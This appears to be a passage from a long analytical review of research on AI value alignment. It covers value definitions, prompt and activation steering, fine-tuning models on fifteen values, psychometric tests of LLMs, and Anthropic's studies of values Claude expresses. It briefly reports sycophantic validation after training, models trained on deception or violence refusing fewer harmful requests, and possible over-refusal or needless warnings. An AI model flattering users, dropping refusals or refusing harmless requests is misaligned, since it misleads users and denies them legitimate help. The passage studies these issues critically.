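| Does it say how many people judged the responses? | 29 of the 94 papers do | 64% |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 87% do | 84% |

The other five questions are whether a paper assumes one basic value or several, whether its approach is abstract or concrete, whether values belong to individuals or groups, whether AI can develop values of its own, and whether AI should follow human values.

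Some of these results are much more reliable than others. Readers mostly agreed about measurability, preferences and utility maximisation, but they agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treats values as static. The paper's text gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its table average about 70%. The headline result, on whether a paper defines value, is also less certain than it looks. Two readers who both answer "no" to most papers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and it was only 0.22 for this question.

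The choice of papers also favoured preferences. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count and kept the ones in which value alignment was central. Researchers who cite a paper called *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* are likely to use preferences themselves. The sample covers the well-known work in this tradition. A search that began with philosophy or anthropology would probably have given different percentages.

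A better way to learn from marks is useful whatever the marks stand for, so an engineer might reply that a training method doesn't need a theory of value. One paper in the sample describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that somebody supplies enough feedback. But the method isn't neutral about everything, because a single score can't represent a judge who thinks that no amount of charm makes up for a lie. And if a paper doesn't say who the judges were, readers can't tell whose values the model learned. The finding on utility maximisation is less informative, since reinforcement learning maximises a reward by construction and researchers can use it without believing that people live that way.

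### Prompts

Developers can also ask for a value in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, without changing the model's weights. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,000 short dialogues and a model with 13 billion weights. They asked for either a short reply or a short reply that "aligns with" one of Schwartz's ten values, and used software to detect the value in the text. Naming the value raised the average score from 0.57 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

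The effect varied between values, with self-direction rising from 0.39 to 0.85 but conformity only from 0.44 to 0.54. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that conformity may be too abstract or too dependent on social context to show up in a short reply. Errors by the detector may also have contributed, because it was only moderately accurate on texts that people had labelled, scoring 0.66 out of 1.

Prompted models can also reproduce relations between values. Yehudai and colleagues told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values something, such as power, and then gave them Schwartz's questionnaire. They combined the answers into simulated populations and compared the resulting maps with maps of human answers. The similarity was around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models could have learned this pattern from descriptions of people's behaviour in ordinary texts, or from the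 many publications about Schwartz's theory.

Prompting takes little effort and is easy to reverse, which suits a company whose customers want different things. But a developer can't be sure how a model will interpret a single word, or whether the instruction will still affect its behaviour late in a long conversation. A prompt also shows what a model can do on request, which may differ from what it does when nobody mentions values.

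### Changing activations

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for a pattern associated with a value such as honesty. They collect responses that support honesty and responses that oppose it, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, which some researchers call a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing should make the model behave more honestly, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

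This direction is the closest thing developers have to a part of the model where they could attach a requirement, but it depends on the examples used to find it. If the honest responses are also longer and more formal, the direction will include length and formality. The developer also has to choose how strongly to push the model along the direction and at which layers. Liu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the direction that steered the model most strongly on new questions.

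### Training models on fifteen values

Arora and colleagues studied what else changes when developers train a model to express a particular value. Their fifteen values included honesty, empathy, privacy, justice, creativity and humour, as well as deception and violence, which they chose in order to study the effects on safety. They defined a value as a trait that a model's text can show, whether or not the model holds it inwardly.

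They made the training pairs from four existing sets of preference data.

1. A language model listed the values expressed in each of the two responses.
2. For each target value, the researchers kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it.
3. If that response was the one the original judges had rejected, they reversed the mark, so that training always rewarded the value.

By this procedure's counts, the original judges had rejected the response that expressed honesty in 55% of the 31,483 pairs for honesty. They had rejected the deceptive response in 62% of the pairs for deception, which is only somewhat more often. The labels contain errors, and a response can be honest but useless. Still, a developer who trained on these data unchanged would not reliably reward honesty.

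Human annotators checked 100 examples for each value and confirmed the label in 77% of cases on average. They confirmed 99% of the labels for violence but only 38% of those for empathy, perhaps because people expect an assistant to be empathetic and notice empathy only when it is stronger than usual.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of each of eight open models on each value. Some were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others had already received some or all of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The researchers tested the models with 6,360 prompts, which combined 212 political topics with three ways of framing each topic and ten kinds of request, such as an essay or a bad rap. The table shows how often the OLMo-2 models expressed the target value, averaged over the fifteen values.

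| OLMo-2 model | No change | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Partly trained as an assistant | 2.8% | 25.5% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| Fully trained as an assistant | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In the finished assistant, training alone made very little difference, and nearly all of the combined effect came from the prompt. Arora and colleagues measured the main side effects with training and the prompt combined, so these results don't show the side effects of the training pairs alone.

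Inducing one value usually brought out related ones, such as innovation with creativity, fairness with justice, and respect and transparency with honesty. Some of this overlap comes from the labels, since few people could tell creative text from innovative text. Some values were also easier to induce than others. Justice appeared in about half the responses or more after training on 3,590 pairs, while curiosity never appeared in much more than a quarter, even with 15,758 pairs. The test topics may explain part of this gap, because an essay on fascism gives a writer more reason to mention justice than to express curiosity.

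When the researchers tried to induce deception in models that already had assistant training, the most common values in the output were transparency and accountability. They conclude that the earlier safety training prevailed. That is probably right, but a successfully deceptive essay would also look transparent to a model that reads only the essay.

To test safety, the researchers counted how many of 500 harmful requests each model refused. Models trained or prompted for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models, while those trained or prompted for violence or deception refused less often. Creativity, which seems harmless, reduced refusals even more than violence and deception did. Because all the requests were harmful, the test can't show whether the more cautious models also began to refuse reasonable ones.

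Training on any of the fifteen values made the models express more empathy and validate users more. The researchers describe this as greater sycophancy, or flattery, but they didn't test for it directly. A model that validates a grieving person by saying their feelings make sense may well be right. A direct test would have a user assert something false and check whether the model agrees. Developers have reason to run that test after training on any value, especially since scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed and so wouldn't have revealed the shift.

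### Side effects around Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's circle predicts which values people find hard to pursue together, so it might also predict the side effects of changing one value in a model. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tested this with 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action. They asked four models to judge the actions before and after an attempt to strengthen security or to suppress power, stimulation or hedonism.

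For each situation, they calculated how far the model's score for each of the ten values had shifted. They then calculated the correlation between the shifts of every pair of values across situations. It is high if, whenever the model gives more weight to security, it also gives more weight to tradition. With R_ij for the correlation between values i and j, the overall tax is

√(sum of all R_ij²) / √10.

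Any joint movement counts as a tax, even a welcome one, because the developer didn't ask for it.

As written, the formula can't give a result below 1, because each value correlates perfectly with itself. The reported figures for prompting lie between 0.09 and 0.15, so they presumably leave out the ten self-correlations. If so, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between the shifts of two different values, which means the values shifted largely, but not entirely, independently.

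Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different taxes. Prompts to suppress power, for instance, produced a gain of 0.12 with a tax of 0.14 in GPT-4o-mini, and a gain of 0.11 with a tax of 0.09 in DeepSeek-V3.2. But the gains varied far more than the taxes, from 0.83 for suppressing hedonism in one model to −0.18 for suppressing stimulation in another, where the attempt backfired. A developer would learn more from these results by first checking whether the intervention worked at all.

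The two training methods, tested only on a small Qwen model, show the same thing. DPO reached a gain of 0.125. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, never gained more than 0.029 and often made results worse. The paper's discussion says supervised fine-tuning had the higher gain, but its table shows that DPO did.

Whichever value the researchers targeted, shifts in conformity, tradition and security were often the most closely tied to shifts in other values. These three are neighbours on Schwartz's circle of ten values, so the result fits his theory. But three neighbouring values are modest evidence for the whole circle, and some of the strongest links joined values from distant parts of it.

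### Predicting how a trained value spreads

If developers could predict the side effects of training a model on a value, they could revise their list of values before training. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects for the 66 values they had taken from Claude's constitution. They trained four open models, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, on one value at a time. For 49 of the values, they found enough existing preference data to use 4,000 pairs per value. They also trained on invented examples.

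They tested the results on 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. Suppose a model sides with privacy in a share *a* of the situations that involve it, and in a share *a′* after training on honesty. The effect of honesty on privacy is

- (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share went up, and
- (a′ − a) / a if it went down.

A rise from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 45% gives −0.25.

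The researchers then tested which measures of similarity between values predicted these effects. Similarity of meaning, calculated from written descriptions of the values, had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects, so it was almost useless as a predictor. Similarity between directions in the model's activations did much better, at 0.45. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects may not be. For example, honesty may affect privacy more than privacy affects honesty.

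A correlation of 0.45 can help a team decide which side effects to test for first, but it isn't strong enough to justify skipping the tests. For people who write value lists, the result for descriptions matters more. Careful definitions help people understand a list and apply it consistently, but they don't show which of its values will rise or fall together when a developer trains a model on one of them.

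Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 lists of six values, chosen at random so that some lists were more coherent than others. A list is more coherent when the activation directions for its values are more similar on average. To test each model, they inserted an earlier reply that went against its list, as though the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values or kept going against them. Models trained on more coherent lists returned more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence calculated from descriptions had no clear relation to how often models returned.

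A company could use this finding to make its model better at resisting pressure, but the easiest way to make a list of values coherent is to remove those that conflict with the rest. An assistant trained on a list with honesty but without kindness might resist pressure better but still be unsuitable for work with patients.

The same approach can group values by how a model treats them. Applying it to 266 values observed in conversations with Claude produced four groups: rigorous work, the long-term welfare of society, professional and intellectual integrity, and support for people's relationships and emotional growth. These groups matched the measured effects of training better than two earlier classifications did, one of which drew on theories of human values.

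### From trust to a count of guesses

The steps from value to norm to design requirement also work for a trained model, except that the last step has to be a test of behaviour. Users' trust in an assistant, for example, is justified only if it tells them when it can't answer reliably, because they can't check most of what it says.

1. **Value:** users have good grounds for trusting the assistant's answers.
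2. **Norm:** the assistant admits when it doesn't know something. OpenAI's Spec contains a norm of this kind under honesty.
3. **Requirement:** when the assistant can't answer a factual question correctly, it declines to answer.
4. **Measure:** of the questions the assistant fails to answer correctly, the share on which it guesses.

The guessing rate is W / (W + D), where W is the number of wrong answers and D is the number of questions the assistant declines. Of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, an assistant with a guessing rate of 60% answers 60% wrongly and declines 40%, while an assistant with a rate of 10% declines 90%.

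The measure doesn't include how many questions an assistant gets right, so we can't conclude from it that the second assistant's answers deserve more trust. In the table, the two assistants are models A and B, and each is asked 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |
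| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | None given |

Model C never answers and gets a perfect score. Model B scores far better than A, but both mislead users six times, and B's answers are about twice as likely to be wrong. The measure also misses lucky guesses because it counts them as right answers.

A team could fix this by giving one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer. Model C would then score zero. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it gains p − k(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 75% with a penalty of three.

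Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer means deciding how many right answers make up for one wrong one. The penalty should be different for a quiz app than for a service that answers questions about medicines, and people who depend on the answers should have a say in setting it.

The measure also covers only the reliability part of trust. The team needs another norm, with its own test, for whether the assistant serves its users' interests.

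Finally, training a model to guess less will probably change its other behaviour too. The model may decline questions it used to answer correctly, or hedge when a user needs a plain answer quickly. The developer can check by asking the same questions before and after training and counting those the model no longer answers correctly.

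## Measuring the values that AI models express

The guessing rate measures one requirement that a team chose in advance. Researchers have also studied more broadly which values appear in a model's responses. They look for expressed values, the considerations about what is good or right that a response states or shows. Suppose a user complains that her work no longer matches the job she accepted. If the model suggests that she propose a new role to her manager, the response expresses personal agency. If it suggests building new skills in the meantime, it expresses professional growth. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Values in the Wild* to explain how they labelled hundreds of thousands of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude.

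A response can express a value that the model doesn't hold. We usually say a person holds a value if it affects what she does in many situations, including some where she loses something by acting on it. A single text can't show this, since a speechwriter can praise thrift and still be careless with money. Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that guides how a model settles on a response, but they could observe only the responses. Their labels can therefore show that a response fits a value, but not that the value produced it. A questionnaire instead measures how a model describes itself when asked.

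### Questionnaires made for people

A psychological test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its authors intend. A test can be reliable without being valid, as when someone uses shoe size to measure intelligence. As *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, psychologists check both properties on a sample that represents the people who will take the test. A questionnaire that passed these checks with people may still be unreliable or invalid for language models.

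Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire of 300 statements. Some statements describe a trait and others describe its opposite, so nobody should agree with both kinds. Let F be a respondent's average answer to the first kind and R the average answer to the second. On a scale from 1 to 5,

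- trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2, and
- bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3.

An anxious person might average 4.5 on statements about worrying and 1.5 on statements about staying calm. This gives an anxiety score of 4.5 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both gets an anxiety score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1, because it tends to agree regardless of what the statement says.

This kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, but only 9–16% of those between people. Five models gave the same answer to every statement. The ten proprietary models showed less bias than the open ones, though still about twice the human median on two of the five traits. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) similarly found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between 50 models' answers to 45 human questionnaires, so tests with different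 names may partly measure the same thing.

Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, not values. Schwartz's scoring method should remove some of this bias, because it subtracts each respondent's average. But a model's ranking of the values can still be misleading.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models a longer and a shorter version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They also calculated how likely each model was to write ready-made responses to 104 real requests, such as requests for advice about a family conflict. A response counted as expressing a value if people who held that value tended to find it close to their own thinking. The two versions of the questionnaire produced similar rankings of the ten values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaires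 and the likely responses was only about 0.3, ranging from slightly negative in some models to 0.72 in another. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the likely responses than in the longer questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

Questionnaire items make it fairly obvious which value they measure, so a model can give the socially desirable answer. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide their purpose, the models answered less consistently. A weakness of the comparison is that the models did not write the five ready-made responses. But when the researchers ranked these by likelihood alongside ten responses the model had written, the best of the five typically came fourth out of fifteen, so they were not outlandish.

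### Labelling 308,210 conversations

Huang and colleagues studied what Claude wrote to its users instead of using questionnaires. They started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded each conversation from 1 to 4 by how much subjective judgement it required. Naming the capital of France is level 1, explaining photosynthesis is level 2, planning two weeks in Italy is level 3, and discussing whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. The researchers kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

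This filter makes the task manageable, but it discards some conversations in which values matter. For example, a question about the symptoms of diabetes counts as level 2, even though the person asking may be frightened and the response can be kind or brusque.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and named the values in Claude's responses in one to four words each, without a preset list. Its instructions were to look for values that the response endorsed, introduced or implied by redirecting the user. To protect privacy, nobody at Anthropic read these conversations, and the system dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few of them. This produced 3,307 different values, averaging four per conversation.

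The paper illustrates the labelling with an example from a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which a user asks for shorter titles for products such as artificial cakes. The labels for the responses were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. When a stricter instruction limited the count to values that the responses stated outright, the result was "none".

The most common labels for Claude's values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). The most common user value was authenticity, at only 3.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude's values are concentrated while people's are more diverse.

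Part of this contrast comes from how they counted. For users, they included only explicitly stated values, which more than half of the conversations lacked. The five most common values make up about 24% of all the values found in Claude's responses, and by the same calculation about 8% of those found in users' messages. This gap is threefold, while the one between 23.4% and 3.8% is about sixfold. The users were also a large and varied group, so we should expect their values to differ more than those of a few closely related models.

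To organise the 3,307 values, the researchers converted them into embeddings and grouped them by meaning, first into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. A model named the clusters and the researchers edited the names.

| Domain | What it covers | Share of all values found |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Getting things done efficiently and to a good standard | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Acquiring knowledge and reasoning carefully | 22.2% |
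| Social | Relationships, community and respect | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, security and ethical treatment | 13.9% |
| Personal | Growth, self-expression and psychological well-being | 11.1% |

The researchers set the number of domains at five in advance, so that number is not a finding. The lower levels are more informative. For example, autonomy appears as patient autonomy in health care and learner autonomy in education. "Healthy boundaries" is especially common in relationship advice.

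Huang and colleagues also found that the values Claude expressed match Anthropic's aim of making it helpful, honest and harmless. This is weak evidence that training worked, because a list of more than 3,000 values would contain examples of almost any three aims. Some of the rarest labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were more useful because they helped the researchers find conversations in which users might have got round Claude's safeguards.

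### How people checked the labels

Six annotators checked the method on other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. They reviewed 90 for the filter and 80 for the other labels.

| What they checked | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| Whether the conversation was subjective | 97.8% |
| Values in Claude's responses | 98.8% |
| Values that users stated | 93.8% |
| How the response treated the user's values | 90.0% |

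The figure of 98.8% means that the annotators rejected the labels in one of 80 cases. They thought of values they might have named, then judged whether the model's labels covered these and followed from sensible reasoning. They didn't label the conversations independently, and accepting a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test whether two annotators would agree with each other.

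The annotators also found it hard to tell when Claude was being more helpful or professional than an assistant is ordinarily supposed to be. Huang and colleagues kept default values such as helpfulness and professionalism because they make up much of what Claude expresses. That is reasonable for describing Claude, but labels that fit almost any competent answer don't help developers much.

It was also hard to tell whose values a text expressed when users asked Claude to write something for them. If Claude writes a prayer, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it is a value of the person who will say the prayer. The problem was worse for marketing copy than for fiction, because readers of fiction expect the characters' values to differ from the author's.

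### Supporting and resisting users' values

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also classified how each response treated the values that the user had expressed or strongly implied. It found such values in 64.3% of the conversations. The paper's percentages for the different treatments add up to 64.3%, so they are shares of all the subjective conversations. The right-hand column recalculates them as shares of the conversations in which the user expressed values.

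| Treatment of the user's values | All subjective conversations | Those with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude therefore supported users' values in about two-thirds of the cases where users expressed any, rather than in the "nearly 45%" given in the paper. It resisted them in about one case in twelve. Reframing, which means accepting the user's concern but redirecting it, was most typical of conversations about mental health and relationships. For example, a user might want to improve their looks and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Strong resistance, which includes refusals, was most typical when users wanted harmful or explicit content.

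The share for strong support is probably too high. The annotators noticed that the classifier often assigned this label when a user had asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post, where the task is to argue for the user's view.

Claude expressed the same value as the user in about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user stated one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate or sycophantic. The label "honesty" could apply both to a response that praises a user's honesty while pointing out a mistake in their essay and to a response that only praises their honesty.

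### Four axes, three models and twenty languages

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a follow-up with newer models. The researchers combined the 3,307 values into 339 and sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally across Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and across the 20 most common languages. A model marked each value as present or absent in Claude's responses. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, and summarised the main patterns in four axes.

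The table gives each model's average position in standard deviations, a measure of how much conversations typically differ from the average.

| Axis | Average position of the models | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Sonnet 4.6: 0.14 towards deference; Opus 4.6: 0.09 towards deference; Opus 4.7: 0.24 towards caution | Arabic: deference; English: caution |
| Warmth or rigour | Sonnet 4.6: 0.17 towards warmth; Opus 4.6: 0.10 towards rigour | Hindi and Arabic: warmth; English and Russian: rigour |
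| Depth or brevity | Opus 4.7: 0.23 towards depth; Sonnet 4.6: 0.14 towards brevity; Opus 4.6: 0.08 towards brevity | English: depth; Arabic: brevity |
| Candour or execution | Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution | Dutch: candour; Indonesian: execution |

Candour here means being open about mistakes and uncertainty, while execution means giving a polished, confident answer. Opus 4.6 appears to lean furthest towards rigour, although Anthropic says Opus 4.7 does. The three samples were the same size, so the models' averages must sum to zero. Sonnet averages 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averages 0.10 towards rigour, which leaves about 0.07 towards rigour for Opus 4.7.

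These differences are small. The largest, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But a small shift in the average can matter more at the extremes. On the same assumption, conversations at least two standard deviations towards caution would be more than twice as common with Opus 4.7 than with Sonnet 4.6.

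Anthropic describes the direction of the differences between languages but gives no figures. The differences are largest for warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. Anthropic suggests that if a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each asked Claude, in their own language, to assess an identical business plan, they might form different opinions of its quality. If only the Russian speaker learns about a serious flaw, the assistant falls short of universal usability. But Hindi speakers may also expect and prefer the warmer tone they get. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences or which of them users want.

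The four axes capture 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study, this is 15% of what remains after adjusting for task, topic and users' values. By comparison, four axes would capture little more than 1% if all 339 values varied independently and equally.

Still, the four axes don't capture the other 85%, so two conversations with the same position on all four can express very different values. A hospital that knows a model leans towards caution can't infer whether it will respect a patient's decision to refuse treatment. Some of the 85% must be specific values like this, and some is probably labelling error, but we can't tell from the figure how much is each.

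The choice of model explains little of the variation, even along the axes. It accounts for about 3% on deference and caution, where the models differ most. Since all four axes together capture 15% of the total variation, the differences between the three models in the table amount to less than half a percent of that total. A company choosing between them would learn more from testing them on its own customers' questions than from comparing their profiles.

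### Moral judgements in sixty clusters

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the values that models and people express about the same situations. It used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others judge whether the poster behaved acceptably. A model rewrote each dilemma so that it no longer resembled a Reddit post. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and explained their judgements.

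Software for detecting moral values found 3,783 different expressions in the explanations. The researchers grouped these into 73 clusters by meaning, and five annotators merged and corrected the clusters until 60 remained. The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common accounted for 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy was the most common on each, with 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

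Russo and colleagues also calculated normalised entropy, which is 0 if every explanation appeals to the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for the models, and the gap was wider for dilemmas on which people disagreed.

The models drew on a narrower range of values than Reddit users in this test, but the test's design may explain some of the difference. Each model was instructed to be an impartial evaluator and explain itself concisely, whereas Reddit users wrote however they liked. The test also compared a few models with a large crowd, and one person advising on many dilemmas might also appeal to the same few values each time.

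### A list built from official documents

Huang's and Russo's teams both derived their categories from texts. In *ABench*, Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) started instead from Chinese official frameworks and sociological literature. They divided three broad dimensions (social order, survival guarantee and civilisation progress) into 16 core values, such as democracy, health and harmony, and these into 158 narrower ones. Experts then wrote 2,895 questions by hand. Each question gives the model a role and is designed to make it violate a value. In one, the model plays a police captain who has to argue that voters in border counties should pass a security check before voting.

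The model Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored the answers from 0 to 100, using criteria it had generated from the experts' reference answers. Of the 16 models tested, only Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above 60, with an average of 86.26. Kimi K2 Thinking came second with 56.08, and GPT-5.1 scored 41.72. Doubao was also one of the models tested, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. It gave itself 43.87, and two other judges gave it about 44 on a sample of the questions. The judges therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

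Yang and colleagues describe *ABench* as a regional test, not a measure of universal ethics. The distinction matters most for values such as human rights, where more than half of the questions contain content specific to China. A low score there may mean that a model doesn't know Chinese law, or that it answered from a different conception of human rights.

### How the choice of list shapes the finding

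| Study | Source of the categories | Number of categories | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Labels that a model wrote while reading conversations | 3,307 values in five domains | Practical and epistemic values make up over half of what Claude expresses |
| Russo and colleagues | Moral values that software found in explanations | 60 | Models rely on a narrower range of values than people |
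| Yang and colleagues | Official frameworks and sociological literature | 158 under 16 core values | 15 of 16 models score below 60 |

Autonomy was by far the most common value in the models' moral explanations, but it isn't among the ten most common labels that Huang and colleagues found for Claude. This is partly because users often ask Claude for marketing copy or help with a job application rather than moral judgements. Huang and colleagues also counted clarity and efficiency as values, and they listed patient autonomy, team autonomy and learner autonomy separately. Autonomy would have ranked higher if they had merged the three autonomy labels.

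The number of categories also affects how diverse a model appears. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04% of the time, which makes Claude look extremely varied, but most of that variety disappears when the values are grouped into five domains. No number of categories is simply correct. Russo and colleagues' best result was only 0.09 on a standard score for how well clusters separate, which runs from −1 to 1, so a list of 50 or 80 values might have been nearly as good.

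In one experiment, Russo and colleagues isolated the effect of the value list. They sampled values that people had used when discussing a similar topic, and asked models to judge the dilemmas with those values in mind. With the 60-value list, the average gap between the shares of people and models that found the behaviour acceptable fell from 22 to 8 percentage points. The same procedure with the six categories of moral foundations theory, such as loyalty and fairness, brought no improvement. The finer categories apparently carried more useful information, though the 60 values had the advantage of coming from the same forum as the judgements.

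Different lists can lead to opposite verdicts on the same text. In an *ABench* question, an ageing football captain who can no longer keep up wants an open letter that forces the coach to let him start every match. Most models wrote the letter and scored 0. Under Huang and colleagues' method, such a response would probably count as strong support for the user's values, with labels such as helpfulness. A developer who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge the model.

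### Whether a label tracks behaviour

In both Anthropic studies, a Claude model labelled the output of Claude models. In the 2026 study, the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models compared. Huang and colleagues point out that a Claude model might overcount helpfulness because its own training emphasised it, but might also be better at identifying the principles behind a response. Overcounting helpfulness equally in every conversation would inflate the totals without creating differences between models. However, the comparison would be biased if Sonnet detected its own style of warmth more readily than that of Opus.

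Anthropic checked for language effects by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but couldn't rule them out. It also says the profiles fit the impressions of users and staff. The Decoder points out that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions of its models isn't an independent check.

A more basic problem is that a response can sound caring but overlook a danger to the user. Suppose a user who takes blood thinners asks how much ibuprofen she can take for a headache. One response may sympathise with her pain and give the usual dose without asking about other medicines. A blunter response may ask about them and prevent a dangerous bleed. A labeller that judges by tone would rate the first response as more caring.

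Researchers could test for this by writing four versions of the response: one with both the kind words and the question about other medicines, one with only the kind words, one with only the question, and one with neither. The label "care" tracks conduct if it appears mainly when the response contains the question. If it appears whenever the words are kind, it tracks tone, and the researchers should rename it or change the instructions.

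They could also have people and models from several companies label a random sample of conversations without seeing one another's labels. Agreement beyond chance would show that the labels don't depend on one company's model, though all the labellers could still mistake a warm tone for care.

Stronger evidence would come from predicting new behaviour. Song and colleagues did something like this with people. They used four-fifths of the participants to work out which responses went with which values, then found that questionnaire answers from the remaining fifth predicted which responses those participants found closest to their own thinking. For a model, researchers could collect labels from ordinary conversations and then observe it in situations where acting on the value has a downside. If the label "honesty" tracks behaviour, models that receive it more often should also be more likely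 to admit a mistake that the user hasn't noticed. The researchers would have to count the admissions instead of asking a labeller how honest the responses seem.

The same caveat applies to experiments that change a model. Anthropic proposes adjusting the training or the system prompt and checking whether the model's position on the axes moves as expected. A shift towards caution would show that training affects the labels. To find out whether the model had become more careful, researchers would also need to count the real hazards it pointed out and the harmless requests it met with warnings.

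Anthropic also suggests asking users about their well-being, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions. A friendly tone alone can raise trust, so the answers about decisions would probably be the most informative, especially if researchers also checked how those decisions turned out.

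## Value pluralism and what it asks of engineers

Russo and colleagues found that AI models draw on a narrower range of values than people do, so developers may want to make them more pluralistic. But "pluralism" can refer to three separate claims, each of which requires something different of developers.

### Three claims with one name

- **There are several basic values.** Philosophers call this view value pluralism. Monists believe instead that there is one basic value, such as pleasure or well-being, and that other things are valuable only because they contribute to it.
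- **Reasonable people rank values differently.** This claim is about people, and surveys can provide evidence for it.
- **A system should serve people of many outlooks.** This is an aim for design.

The first claim can be true without the other two. Suppose honesty and kindness are both basic values, and every nurse in a hospital puts honesty first when the two conflict. The nurses don't disagree, and an assistant built only for them doesn't need to serve any other outlook.

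People can disagree about which values a design should prioritise even if value pluralism is false. Two sisters may both believe that only happiness matters in the end, but disagree about whether privacy or safety does more for their father's happiness. They would then choose different alarms for his flat.

The third can be true without either of the others. A public library director might think there is one basic value and one reasonable way to rank everything else. She could still want the library's AI assistant to help readers of every religion, because readers would be unhappy if it didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) similarly says that a political defence of tolerance doesn't have to assume there are several basic values. Pluralists also don't have to be relativists, since they can believe in several basic values and still think a racist's values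 are wrong.

A team can use a list of thirteen values without accepting the first claim. Almost everyone accepts that many things are valuable, and a monist could read the list as thirteen things that contribute to well-being. According to Blum, monism dominated the history of philosophy but has only a few defenders today. Pluralists disagree about how many basic values there are and which ones they are, so a designer can't take a finished list from them.

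### The case for several basic values

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that goods such as liberty and equality conflict at the most basic level, and that we sometimes have no reasoned way to choose between them. Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker supported pluralism with an argument about regret. Suppose a housing association correctly decides that its tenants need a fall alarm, even though the alarm records their movements. The association can still reasonably regret the loss of privacy. If safety and privacy were only amounts of one basic value, the better option would contain more of that value, and there would be nothing to regret.

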